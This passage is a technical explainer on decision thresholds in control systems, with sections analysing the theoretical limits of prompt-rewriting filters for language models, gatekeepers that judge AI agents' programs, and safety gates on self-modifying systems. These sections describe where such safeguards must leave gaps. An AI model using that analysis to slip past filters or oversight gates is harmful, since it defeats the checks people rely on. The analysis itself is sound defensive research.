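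PPO, another standard training method, produced a policy that moved points clockwise on the upper half of the circle and anticlockwise on the lower half. With noise of magnitude 0.1, a point that started directly opposite the target was still near there after 4 seconds.

### Hysteresis, step by step

De Priester and colleagues add memory to the controller, so that it keeps its chosen direction near the dividing line. For the circle, their method has seven steps:

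1. Train an ordinary policy for the whole circle.
2. Find the critical points, where a tiny change of position reverses the direction of travel. The circle has one, at 180 degrees.
3. Split the circle there into an upper half and a lower half.
4. Assign the clockwise policy to the upper half and the anticlockwise policy to the lower half.
5. Extend each half past the critical point by running the motion backwards for half a second. The clockwise region now goes from 0 to about 203 degrees and the anticlockwise region from about 157 to 360, so they overlap for 47 degrees.
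6. Train each policy further on its extended region.
7. Store a mode q, which is 0 for clockwise and 1 for anticlockwise. The controller follows the policy for the stored mode and changes the mode only when a reading falls outside that mode's region.

Suppose the point is at 180 degrees and the stored mode is clockwise. Noise of 0.1 radians is about 6 degrees, so the readings lie between 174 and 186 degrees. All are well inside the clockwise region, so the point keeps moving clockwise, away from the critical point.

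According to de Priester and colleagues, the extra training is no more demanding than the original training. It starts from the existing policy, and each new policy has to learn only one direction. The original network had to learn to reverse direction at a single point, which is hard for a continuous function.

The researchers then repeated both tests, giving the ordinary policy and the controller with hysteresis the same noise signals. On the circle, they started from 135, 162, 180, 198 and 225 degrees. The ordinary policy again got stuck at 180, while the controller with hysteresis reached the target from all five angles. From 162 and 198 degrees, it went clockwise or anticlockwise depending on which mode the researchers had stored at the start. In the obstacle test, the ordinary policy crashed near the dividing line, but the controller with hysteresis passed the obstacle from all five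 starting points.

### How wide the overlap must be for hysteresis

De Priester and colleagues state that the overlap must be wider than the magnitude of the noise. In the obstacle test, they infer an overlap of at least 0.11 from the starting points where the stored mode determined the side, and compare it with the noise of 0.1. But an overlap of 0.11 is not enough for a guarantee if the error can reach 0.1 in either direction.

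Suppose the "left" mode ends when a reading falls below −0.055 and the "right" mode ends when a reading rises above 0.055, with left positive. A vehicle at 0 can get a reading of −0.08, which changes the mode to "right", and then a reading of 0.08, which changes it back. As at the yellow light, the overlap must be at least twice the largest error of 0.1, or 0.2. With limits at −0.15 and 0.15, the mode changes to "right" only when a reading falls below −0.15, so the true position must be below −0.05. Later readings stay below 0.05 as the vehicle moves right, so they can't change the mode back. On the circle, the overlap is about 0.8 radians, which is ample.

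Both sides must also remain reachable throughout the overlap. Suppose a vehicle moves forward at 1 metre per second and sideways at up to 1 metre per second, and the obstacle is 0.6 metres wide. From 1 metre away, it can pass on either side if it is no more than 0.7 metres off centre. From 0.4 metres away, it must be within 0.1 metres of the centre, and from 0.3 metres away, it must be exactly in the centre. The region where the vehicle can safely switch sides therefore narrows as it approaches, and it must settle on a side while that region is still wide enough to tolerate the noise.

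### Why memory escapes the theorem

A controller with hysteresis can go left from a given position on one occasion and right from the same position on another, because its answer depends on a stored mode as well as the present input. The theorem about maps from inputs to answers therefore does not apply. The controller acts on pairs of a position and a mode, and these pairs form two separate copies of the line, one for each mode. Because this space is not connected, a rule on it can be total, deterministic and continuous without being constant. For example, the controller can go left whenever it is in one mode and right whenever it is in the other.

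But the mode itself depends on past readings. If we treat the entire history of readings as a single input, the possible histories again form a connected space, so two almost identical histories must lead to different modes. With limits at −0.15 and 0.15, one vehicle's readings might fall to just above −0.15 and another's to just below it. The first stays in "left" mode while the second changes to "right". This jump is harmless if both sides are still safe there. It also cannot repeat from one reading to the next, as it could at a single threshold. Memory therefore needs an overlap region, as the nondeterministic decision at the yellow light did. A later section describes deployed safety systems that store their last decision.

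### Hybrid controllers since 2025

A hybrid controller combines continuous motion with sudden changes of a stored mode. Poveda and Teel (2025), in *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems*, prefer hybrid controllers to smooth ones near obstacles because arbitrarily small noise can make a smooth controller fail from a set of starting points with positive area. Without noise, that set may have zero area, and a designer might dismiss the failures as too unlikely to matter.

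Their example is a vehicle that must find a signal's source using only measurements of signal strength, while avoiding an obstacle. They cover the space around the obstacle with two overlapping regions. Each region has its own cost function, which falls towards the source and rises to infinity at the region's edge, so a vehicle that always moves to lower its cost stays inside the region. A stored mode determines which function the vehicle uses.

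The vehicle decides when to switch by comparing the two costs. With one permitted choice of settings, it may switch once its current cost is 1.2 times the other, and must switch by the time the ratio reaches 1.3. Just after a switch, the new cost is at most 83 per cent of the old one, so the vehicle has to travel some distance before it can switch back. In a simulation, the vehicle switched regions after about 30 seconds and then reached the neighbourhood of the source.

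*Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (Matias and Silvestre, 2025) deals with safety filters, which adjust a controller's commands as little as possible to keep the system out of an unsafe region. Such a filter can keep a vehicle safe but leave it stopped behind an obstacle, so that it never reaches the goal on the far side. Earlier hybrid designs avoided this by surrounding the obstacle with a shell of two overlapping regions, but the shell could block off much more space than the obstacle itself.

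Matias and Silvestre enclose the obstacle in any bounded convex shape with flat faces. The space beyond each face is free of the obstacle and has no hole, so an ordinary continuous controller works there. Their controller keeps the system beyond one face and steers it toward an intermediate target. When the system gets close to that target, the controller switches to another face and target, and the last target is the goal. They prove that the system always reaches the goal safely and test the method in simulations.

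A car can need a hybrid controller even without an obstacle. Because it cannot move sideways, no smooth rule that depends only on its current state can reliably bring it to rest at a chosen position and heading. *A Safe Hybrid Control Framework for Car-like Robot with Guaranteed Global Path-Invariance* (Wang, Akhtar and Sanfelice, 2025) combines a controller that brings a car-like robot close to a path from anywhere with another that keeps it on the path once it is near. Hysteresis prevents rapid switching between the two when sensor readings are noisy. The evidence for the complete system also comes from simulations.

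### Deliberate noise instead of memory

Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, avoids both memory and jumps by adding random noise to the controls. The controller pulls the system straight towards the goal with a strength proportional to the distance. The noise is proportional to the square of the distance, so it vanishes at the goal. A system stuck behind an obstacle eventually wanders round it, and it reaches the goal with probability one from every starting point.

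This is consistent with the result of Zou and colleagues, who require arrival by a fixed time. Elamvazhuthi proves that the average time to get near the goal is finite, but there is no deadline that every run meets. A pocket in a non-convex obstacle can trap the system for a long time. The model also lets the system touch the obstacle and reflects it back into the free space, which may suit a slow robot with a bumper but not a car approaching a tree.

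### Robot policies that turn noise into actions

Many recent vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, use random noise in a different way. They draw a list of random numbers z from a normal distribution and transform it into an action with a map that is continuous in z. In principle, the same model can then pass an obstacle on the left for some values of z and on the right for others.

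Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove that such a model must sometimes choose an unsafe action. They call the separate groups of safe actions modes, here passing on the left and passing on the right. If one value of z gives a left pass and another gives a right pass, the action changes continuously along any path between those values, so it must be unsafe at some point on the path. Because the unsafe actions form an open set, all values of z close enough to that point also give unsafe actions, and the normal distribution gives every such region a positive probability.

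The randomised brake monitor in the previous section avoided this problem because its output jumped at a threshold. The robot model's output has no such jump, so some of its random draws land in the gap.

Suppose a single random number z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, determines how far to the left of an obstacle's centre a robot passes. The robot is safe if it passes at least 1 metre to either side, and collides otherwise. If the distance changes by at most 10 metres per unit of z, z must change by at least 0.2 to get from one safe side to the other, so an interval of z at least that long causes collisions. If the robot goes left and right equally often, this interval lies around zero, and z falls within an interval of length 0.2 there about 8 per cent of the time.

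Soh and Lim prove a general version of this calculation. Let the modes lie at least 2W apart, with only unsafe actions within distance W of each one. Let the action change by at most L per unit of z, as long as z stays within distance R of the origin. Let pᵢ be the probability that z is within that distance and gives an action in mode i, and let q(R) be the probability that z falls outside it. The probability of an unsafe action is then at least

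Σᵢ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ] − q(R),

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The proof surrounds the values of z for each mode with a layer of thickness W/L. These layers do not overlap, and apart from the part beyond distance R, they contain only values that give unsafe actions. A known theorem about the normal distribution gives the smallest probability that each layer can have.

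As an example, suppose there are two modes with p = 0.45 each, and W/L is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.45) is −0.126, and adding 0.1 gives −0.026. Φ(−0.026) is 0.490, so each mode contributes 0.490 − 0.45 = 0.040, and the two together contribute about 0.08. If z consists of two numbers and R is 3, q(R) is 0.011, which lowers the bound to about 0.07.

In this example the two modes already leave up to 10 per cent of the probability for unsafe actions, so the bound seems to add little. But it also limits how large equal modes can be. Leaving aside the tail term, neither can exceed Φ(−W/L), which is 46 per cent when W/L is 0.1. However well the training goes, a model that uses both sides equally has at least these unsafe shares:

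| W/L | Smallest possible share of unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 68% |

A steeper map has a larger L, which lowers the share. Soh and Lim note that designers usually prefer smooth maps, which make training more stable and give similar actions for similar random numbers.

At 8 per cent per obstacle, a robot has a 57 per cent chance of at least one unsafe action over ten obstacles.

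### Experiments with separated strips

Soh and Lim tested the bound on two common kinds of model, flow matching and diffusion. Each action was a point in the plane, and the safe actions formed parallel strips with forbidden gaps between them. They trained the models only on safe actions, then drew a million actions from each. The models still produced actions in the gaps. The unsafe share could rise roughly in proportion to the number of strips, and it also rose with W/L, as the theorem predicts.

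These experiments isolate the effect well, because the models had no images to misread and no unsafe examples to copy. They don't show how often a working robot model fails for this reason. The estimate of L also uses only about two thousand sampled points, which can miss the steepest part of the map.

How long each action lasts matters too. If an action lasts a tenth of a second and the obstacle is 10 metres away, driving straight ahead is safe, so there is no gap between the safe actions on the left and those on the right. Soh and Lim point out that the gap returns when the model plans a longer movement in one go, or when the robot gets so close that going straight leaves no way round. Many robots plan a long movement, carry out only the beginning and then plan again. This lets them postpone choosing a side, but only until the last safe moment.

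### Choosing the side first

A designer who keeps the continuous map can reduce the unsafe share by having the controller rarely choose one side. In the earlier example, if the robot goes right only 1 per cent of the time, the smallest possible unsafe share falls from 8 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If it never goes right, the share can be zero. Soh and Lim describe this as a choice between accepting some unsafe actions and dropping modes.

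Dropping a mode may not be enough once the robot moves. A model might always go left when the robot is on the left of the road and right when it is on the right. If the action also depends continuously on the robot's position, then for each fixed z there is a position in between where the action falls between left and right, as in the experiments of Zou and colleagues. A model that goes left from every position avoids this, but it fails when the left side is blocked.

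Soh and Lim therefore recommend choosing the mode as a separate discrete step. The system first selects "left" or "right", and a continuous map for that side then computes the movement. Because the selection can jump from one side to the other, no random draw has to land between them. They cite two recent systems, VFP and Hybrid Diffusion Planner, that performed better because they include a discrete part of this kind. The selector must still choose a side that is open, and a controller that reselects at every reading needs hysteresis to keep to its choice.

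A system can also generate several candidate plans and check each one before acting. Suppose 92 per cent of the candidates are safe, and the checker accepts 99 per cent of safe plans and 1 per cent of unsafe ones. By Soh and Lim's bounds, a robot that checks up to three candidates carries out an unsafe plan at most 0.09 per cent of the time and rejects all three at most 0.07 per cent of the time. If it rejects all three, it abstains, so it needs a safe fallback, such as stopping before the obstacle.

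## Do the same limits bind prompt filters and gatekeepers of AI agents?

Developers often use a filter to check or rewrite each prompt, the text a user sends, before a language model reads it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved that a filter cannot make every prompt strictly safe if it rewrites prompts continuously and leaves safe ones unchanged. Such a filter outputs another prompt instead of a discrete answer, so the earlier theorem does not cover it directly, but their proof uses the same property of connected spaces.

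### The theorem about rewriting

Let X be a space of prompts with a distance between them, and let f(x) measure how far the model's response to prompt x departs from acceptable behaviour. A prompt x is safe if f(x) < τ and unsafe if f(x) > τ, where τ is a fixed threshold. The filter is a map D that replaces each prompt x with a prompt D(x). Bhatt and colleagues assume that f and D are both continuous.

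*If X is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, and D leaves every safe prompt unchanged, then some prompt z has f(z) = τ and D(z) = z.*

The safe prompts form an open set because f is continuous. If this set contained all its limit points, the remaining prompts would form an open set too, and the two sets would split X. So some prompt z is not safe but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Their scores are below τ, so f(z) is at most τ, and since z is not safe, f(z) is exactly τ. D is continuous and leaves the nearby safe prompts unchanged, so it leaves z unchanged too.

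A one-dimensional example shows how small the failure can be. Let a prompt be a number from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The filter D(x) = min(x, 1 − x) leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns 0.9 into 0.1. It fails only at 0.5, where the output's score is exactly 0.5. A designer could fix this by running the filter with a threshold of 0.49, though this would alter some acceptable prompts. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the theorem is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, and they recommend choosing a threshold where it is.

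In two dimensions this fix may not work. Suppose the unsafe prompts fill a disc and the safe ones surround it. D leaves the edge of the disc unchanged. As the edge shrinks to a point inside the disc, its rewritten version also shrinks to a point and, like the loop around the balloon, must pass through every point in the disc. So every unsafe prompt is the rewritten version of some prompt. Lowering the threshold enlarges the disc but leaves the problem in place. Nobody knows whether real unsafe regions have this shape.

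The theorem still applies to filters that paraphrase safe prompts if the paraphrase keeps the same score. If the filter may change a safe prompt's score by up to ε, its output for some prompt at the threshold τ still scores at least τ − ε. A filter that only had to map safe prompts to safe prompts could replace every prompt with one harmless question, but this would make the model useless.

### Steepness and distance

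Two further results concern prompts near z. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and D stretches distances by a factor of at most K. If x is a distance d from z, then

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LKd.

With L = 2 and K = 1, a prompt 0.05 from z ends up at most 0.1 below the threshold. It may still be safe, so this bound limits the filter's safety margin but doesn't prove that the filter fails. Bhatt and colleagues also apply the bound to chains of tools, where K can grow exponentially with the number of tools. A larger K weakens the bound, although they describe the result as a wider failure band.

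The other result does produce unsafe outputs. Let ℓ be the largest amount by which D changes the score per unit of distance that it moves a prompt. D(x) is at most Kd from z, so D moves x by at most (K + 1)d and lowers its score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. The output is therefore still unsafe if

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)d.

The prompts that satisfy this inequality form an open set, so if any exist, they occupy a positive volume. They exist only if the score rises from z faster than ℓ(K + 1). K is normally at least 1, because D does not move safe prompts, so the score must rise more than twice as fast as the filter lowers it. If ℓ equals L, as with the filter min(x, 1 − x), no prompt qualifies.

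Bhatt and colleagues estimate that one model, Llama-3-8B, meets the condition. They consider a hypothetical filter that moves each prompt to the nearest safe one, with K = 1 and ℓ about 1, and a score that rises by about 5 per unit of distance. These figures are inconsistent. Safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to z, so the nearest safe prompt is essentially no further from x than z is. To bring the score down to τ over that distance, the filter must lower it by about 5 or more per unit of distance, so ℓ cannot be about 1.

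### Filters that rewrite at random

A filter might draw its output at random. Let g(x) be the average score of the possible outputs for prompt x. If g is continuous and equals f on every safe prompt, then by continuity it also equals f at z, so the average score at z is exactly τ. Either every draw at z scores τ, or some draws score above it. For example, if τ is 0.5, half the outputs might score 0.3 and half 0.7.

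This version requires g to be continuous. Bhatt and colleagues point out that it does not apply to a random filter whose probability of rejecting a prompt is discontinuous.

### Prompts are strings of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Strings of tokens are isolated from one another, like images with whole-number pixel values, so every filter on them is continuous and the theorem does not apply directly.

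Bhatt and colleagues respond by extending the scores to a connected space. For any finite set of measured scores, the Tietze extension theorem guarantees a continuous function f on that space that matches them. *From Discrete to Continuous*, a page on the project's website, gives an example with four prompts that score 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95. With τ at 0.5, every continuous f through these scores meets the conditions of Bhatt and colleagues' theorem.

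But the prompt that the filter fails to fix may not be real. If the four prompts sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and straight segments join their scores, the score reaches 0.5 at about 1.43. Suppose the filter D leaves every position up to 1.43 unchanged, and its output then falls steadily to 1 at position 2 and stays at 1 from there on. This filter is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged, and turns both unsafe prompts into the one that scores 0.30, so all four real prompts end up safe. The theorem's fixed point is at 1.43, which doesn't correspond to any text.

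The chain argument for finite inputs, which showed that some readings of the brake monitor are unreliable, does not fill this gap. It depends on having a reason to treat neighbouring inputs alike, which for a distance sensor is measurement error. A prompt filter has no such error because it reads tokens exactly, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. If the filter is a language model, it also introduces jumps when it chooses each output token, whether by highest score or by random draw.

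Bhatt and colleagues prove a separate result for finite sets that does not require continuity. A filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe must turn two different prompts into the same one. If it turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s, it also leaves s unchanged, so both become s. Such a filter can still be completely safe, but the model can receive the same prompt whether the original was safe or unsafe, so any record of suspicious prompts has to be made before the rewriting.

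### Filters that refuse

The theorem does not rule out defences that refuse some prompts. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, another page on the project's website, exempts systems that can abort or redirect a request instead of rewriting the prompt. It also exempts blocklists, discrete classifiers, filters on the model's output, human review, and training that changes the model itself. Many filters in use belong to these groups, yet the paper's introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure it studies.

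Refusal works because the filter's output jumps from one answer to another. "Refused" is a discrete answer, like reported abstention, so a continuous filter on a connected space would have to refuse everything or nothing. But on strings of tokens, a filter can change its answer between neighbouring prompts, and there is no sensor error to make that change unreliable.

### What the experiments tested

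Bhatt and colleagues scored responses from gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and arranged the prompts by two numerical features on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. They filled 82 cells, of which 66 scored above the threshold of 0.5. They then compared the cells that the steepness result predicted would stay unsafe with those that did:

| Filter | Predicted to stay unsafe | Stayed unsafe |
|---|---|---|
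| Leaves every prompt unchanged | 66 | 66 |
| Moves a prompt up to 1 cell | One boundary cell | 55 |
| Moves a prompt up to 3 cells | One boundary cell | 29 |
| Moves a prompt up to 5 cells | One boundary cell | 3 |
| Moves a prompt up to 8 cells | One boundary cell | 0 |
| Smooth, almost sideways movement | 3 | 68 |

The first test could not have failed, because when the filter changes nothing, ℓ is zero and both columns count the cells that score above the threshold. The same is true of two smaller runs, which matched on seven cells each. For the filters that move prompts by whole cells, the result predicted only a boundary cell, and a mismatch there would not have counted against it. These filters are discontinuous, and those with a reach of eight cells or more removed every unsafe prompt.

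Only the last filter tested a substantial prediction, and Bhatt and colleagues call the result their first non-tautological confirmation. They built the filter to move prompts at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which the score falls fastest, which made ℓ only 0.86. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did. But the theorem assumes that safe prompts don't move, and this filter moved all 82 cells, including the 16 that did not score above the threshold. It also left 68 cells unsafe, compared with 66 with no filter, although smoothing of the scores may explain the difference.

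The data also give little support to the assumption that scores vary continuously. The steepest change between two cells was 23.6 per unit of distance. If both features run from 0 to 1, a change that steep moves the score across almost its whole range from one cell to the next. The boundary cell closest to the threshold was 0.375 away from it. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this gap to the coarse grid and expect a finer one to remove it.

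For another model, GPT-5-Mini, the highest score in an earlier survey was exactly 0.5. With the threshold at 0.5, no prompt counted as unsafe, so none of the results applied.

### Gatekeepers that judge programs

AI agents often write programs and submit them to be run. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether to allow it. The gatekeeper is given the rules, reads the code exactly and has no time limit. The limit here comes from undecidability, the fact that no algorithm can answer certain yes-or-no questions correctly in every case.

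Suppose a gatekeeper may approve only programs that never perform a forbidden operation, and must support each approval with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Consider a program that simulates some other computation and performs the forbidden operation only if that computation stops. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. If evidence existed for every safe program, an algorithm could run the computation while searching for evidence that the program is safe. Eventually, either the computation would stop or the search would find the evidence. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

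Under this rule, running an unsafe program long enough always reveals the violation, but no amount of running proves a program safe. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and breaks the rule if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. One other rule requires that a program's published output not depend on a secret, and another requires that a program eventually answer every request. For each of these two rules, evidence can confirm neither every compliant program nor every violation.

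A result by Pérez-Acle resembles the theorem about connected spaces. He proves that evidence can confirm a category of programs only if, for each program in the category, some finite record of its visible behaviour is enough to establish membership. Such categories behave like open sets. A silent program, which never does anything visible, has an empty record, and every program's behaviour extends an empty record. So a confirmable category that contains the silent program contains all programs, and two such categories cannot divide the programs between them.

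Coin tosses do not help. If a randomised gatekeeper gave the right verdict on every program with probability at least 2/3, a deterministic program could simulate it on every possible sequence of one toss, then two, and so on, adding up the probability of each verdict. Only the right verdict's total could pass one half, and it eventually would, so the deterministic program would always find the answer. The same argument works for any accuracy above one half. Tosses also don't help a gatekeeper that must never approve a forbidden program, because each approval uses finitely many tosses and a deterministic search can find it.

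A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so a verdict is wrong if it arrives early enough for the program to act on it before the limit. In a simulation with eight gatekeepers and time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, only the gatekeeper that used all the available time was right about the program built to contradict it.

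Ordinary programs are much easier to test. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, about 1.6 per cent of which were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. The programs were drawn uniformly at random, so these figures do not predict how often a test would miss unsafe code from a real agent.

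A gatekeeper can escape these limits by refusing uncertain cases. It can approve only programs on a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing forbidden. The verifier for Linux kernel extensions, for example, admits only programs it can prove safe. It always reaches a decision and never has to approve a forbidden program, but it rejects some safe ones.

### Gates on self-modification

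In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters. A gate accepts or rejects each change. At each step, let δ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change and t the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the sum of δ over all steps to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of t to be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

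The limit applies to classifiers that judge a change by a set of features, when safe and unsafe changes overlap. Overlap means that any set of features that safe changes sometimes produce is one that unsafe changes sometimes produce too. If the overlap is also strong enough in a technical sense, then

t ≤ C·δᵝ,

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 2/3 and δ falls as 1/n², where n is the number of the step. Then t is at most C divided by n to the power 4/3, and the sum of these bounds is finite. The same happens whenever δ falls as a power of n greater than 1. It need not happen for some slower schedules, such as 1/(n·ln² n), which also have a finite sum.

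Over a fixed number of steps, the limit depends on how well the features separate the two kinds of change. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed for both, with the same standard deviation, and the means are s standard deviations apart. The best classifier then achieves t = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + s). With δ at one in a million, it accepts this many out of a million safe changes on average:

| Separation s | Safe changes accepted |
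|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
| 5 | about 597,000 |

On three simulated control tasks, Scrivens measured separations between 0.06 and 0.09, at which a classifier would be hardly better than accepting changes at random. At a separation of 5, it would accept more than half of the safe changes. If safe and unsafe changes do not overlap, the limit disappears, and a classifier can accept every safe change and no unsafe one. A gap between classes of images removes the limit on image classifiers in the same way. When safe and unsafe changes do overlap, randomising does not help a gate, because mixing two gates only averages their values of δ and t, and no such average lies above the best classifier's curve.

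Scrivens offers verification as an alternative. If the starting parameters are known to be safe by a margin m, and the system's behaviour changes by at most L per unit of change in the parameters, then a gate that accepts only changes smaller than m/L never accepts an unsafe one. The same calculation guarantees that an image classifier's label stays the same within a certain distance of an input.

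Classifying and verifying differ less than Scrivens suggests. The verifier is also a yes-or-no rule, but it uses all the parameters, whereas the theorem's classifier may use only a summary of them. Every change inside the verified ball is safe, so the overlap that the theorem assumes does not exist there when changes are described by their full parameters. A classifier given all the parameters could use the same rule.

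In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested 18 classifier gates on a controller with 240 parameters, and all failed the two conditions. Some gates received all 240 parameters, so the theorem does not explain why those failed. Any gate with a fixed error rate above zero fails the first condition, because its total risk grows without limit.

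The verifier accepted all 500 changes in its own test without an error, but those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers. The changes given to the classifiers were typically about 20 times as large as the radius of the verified ball, so the verifier would have rejected practically all of them.

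## How do safety-critical systems handle decisions near a threshold?

The brake monitor is a made-up example, but engineers have documented how real aircraft and vehicles behave near decision thresholds. In several of these cases, the system's decision mattered less than how its other parts responded when that decision changed.

### A collision-avoidance system that stores its last advisory

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: "weak left", "strong left", "weak right", "strong right" or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. An early prototype looked up its advisories in a very large table. Researchers proposed compressing the table into neural networks, which are now a common test case for verification methods.

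*UR4NNV* (2024) describes a five-by-nine array of 45 networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter, such as the distance to the intruder and the speeds of the two aircraft, and returns a score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the best score. As in an image classifier, the scores are continuous, but the advisory changes abruptly where the two best scores tie.

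The system uses separate networks for each previous advisory, so the same encounter can lead to different advisories. This is hysteresis. Suppose the intruder is almost straight ahead. The network used after "weak left" might keep advising left until the intruder is more than 3 degrees to the left of the nose, while the one used after "weak right" might keep advising right until the intruder is more than 3 degrees to the right.

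*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) models such a controller with states that combine real numbers describing the physical situation and a command from a finite set. The theorem therefore allows a different advisory for each stored command, as with the controllers' stored modes in the previous sections.

However, the networks are not guaranteed to overlap in this way. Each one only approximates its part of the table, and small errors in its scores can move the points where its advisory changes. Choosing the column is another discrete decision. It depends on the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude, which is continuous, but networks exist for only nine values of that time. The choice therefore has eight switching points, and the stored advisory does not stop it from switching back and forth near them.

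### What verification of ACAS Xu has shown

Researchers usually check the networks against ten safety properties. Each property requires every input in a certain region to produce an acceptable output. One rules out "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Unlike a finite number of tests, a proof covers every input in the region, including those arbitrarily close to a switching point.

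But each property concerns a single advisory, so a network could satisfy the example property and still alternate between left and right until it was too late to turn, as de Priester and colleagues' simulated vehicle did in front of its obstacle.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters instead. They divided the possible states into small cells and rounded each state to its cell before passing it to a network, so one run of the network gave the advisory for the whole cell. They then worked backwards in time from the cells where the aircraft collide to find the cells from which the advisories could lead to a collision. When this method could not prove the system safe, they made the cells smaller until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also caused a collision.

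The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each advisory instantly and manoeuvred ideally, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. These assumptions all favoured the networks. Because the sensors were perfect, measurement error near a threshold cannot explain these collisions. The result applies to the networks, and the table they compress may not have the same fault.

The networks remain a research prototype. The industry standard for ACAS Xu, which RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2020, uses lookup tables.

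### Three computers and one threshold

In a system with several computers, the computers can also disagree near a threshold. In the 1980s, NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy tested this kind of system on a modified fighter, the AFTI/F-16. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes the results. Three computers ran the same flight control software, and the aircraft was supposed to keep flying normally after any two failures. Earlier designs had needed at least four computers for this.

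The three computers ran asynchronously, so each read the sensors at slightly different moments. According to Rushby, in *What FM can offer DFCS Design*, the contractor believed that synchronising them would create a single point of failure, because lightning or electromagnetic interference could disrupt all three at once. The system compared the computers' outputs and tolerated a difference of 15 per cent, plus a margin for how fast the output was changing. It excluded a computer after four bad values in a row.

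The three programs were deterministic, but they had different inputs. Suppose each computer compares its own airspeed reading with a threshold of 170 knots, and the errors in the readings are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 knot. The chance that the three answers are not all the same is then:

| True airspeed | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|
| 170 knots | 75% |
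| 171 knots | 40% |
| 172 knots | 7% |
| 173 knots | 0.4% |

As the fixed-margin theorem implies, moving the threshold only moves the range of speeds where disagreement is likely.

### Flight 44

On the aircraft's 44th flight, the pilot was fully pressing a rudder pedal at 170 knots. At lower speeds, the software removed the pilot's rudder commands to keep the aircraft controllable. Sensor noise and the difference in timing gave the three computers airspeed values 3 knots apart, so each let through a different amount of the pedal command.

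Each computer then used its own amount as the starting value of an integrator, which keeps a running total. This made a brief difference persist, and the computers' commands to the canards (small control surfaces near the front of the aircraft) diverged. Each computer's fault check marked the other two as failed.

The aircraft should then have switched to a simpler analogue system. But the designers had assumed that two simultaneous failures were impossible, and an oversight in the software prevented the switch. Although no hardware had failed, the pilot could not reset the system and landed safely with one computer in control.

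There had been warnings on two earlier flights, when the system reported three single-channel failures. The team knew that timing differences might make several channels appear to fail at once, but had accepted the risk.

The hardware was much more reliable than these reports suggested. In 175 hours of flight testing, the only hardware that failed was an electrical connector. Mackall concluded that design oversights had caused more, and more serious, problems than hardware failures or programming errors. He also called the system untestable, because nobody could test every possible timing relationship between the computers.

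### Tolerances that are too narrow or too wide

The fault check is itself a discrete decision about a continuous quantity, the difference between two computers' outputs. Widening the tolerance excludes fewer healthy computers but can let real faults go undetected.

The AFTI/F-16's 36th flight showed the danger of a wide tolerance. An error in the model its designers had used sent the aircraft out of control for about three seconds, during which its body blocked the airflow to a sensor on its side. The tolerance was wide enough to let the wrong reading through. Because the three computers updated their settings four times a second at different moments, the wrong reading led them to calculate different commands. The difference was too small to trigger the fault check on that flight, but in several other flight conditions the same sensor error would have disabled all three computers and left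 the pilot with the analogue backup.

*Formal Specification and Verification of a Fault-Masking and Transient-Recovery Model* (Rushby, 1991) describes another example, the X-29A, an experimental aircraft with one airspeed probe on its nose and two on its sides. The software used the nose probe if its reading was close enough to both side readings. The tolerance had to be large because the side probes were inaccurate in some kinds of flight. If the nose probe had failed and read zero at low speed, the software would still have accepted the reading, and the aircraft would have become unstable. Engineers discovered this in a simulation after 162 flights.

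### Agreeing on the reading before deciding

The computers can vote on a decision after each has made it. The AFTI/F-16 had a software switch that depended on how far the pilot moved the stick and pedals. When one computer changed the switch and the others did not, the fault check reported a hardware failure. The AFTI/F-16 team added a vote on the switch's position, and the new software passed extensive simulations, but the failure report came back on the first flight that repeated the original conditions. The program counted the votes correctly, but each computer still used its own value instead of the result of the vote. The simulations had missed this mistake partly because they did not include sensor noise.

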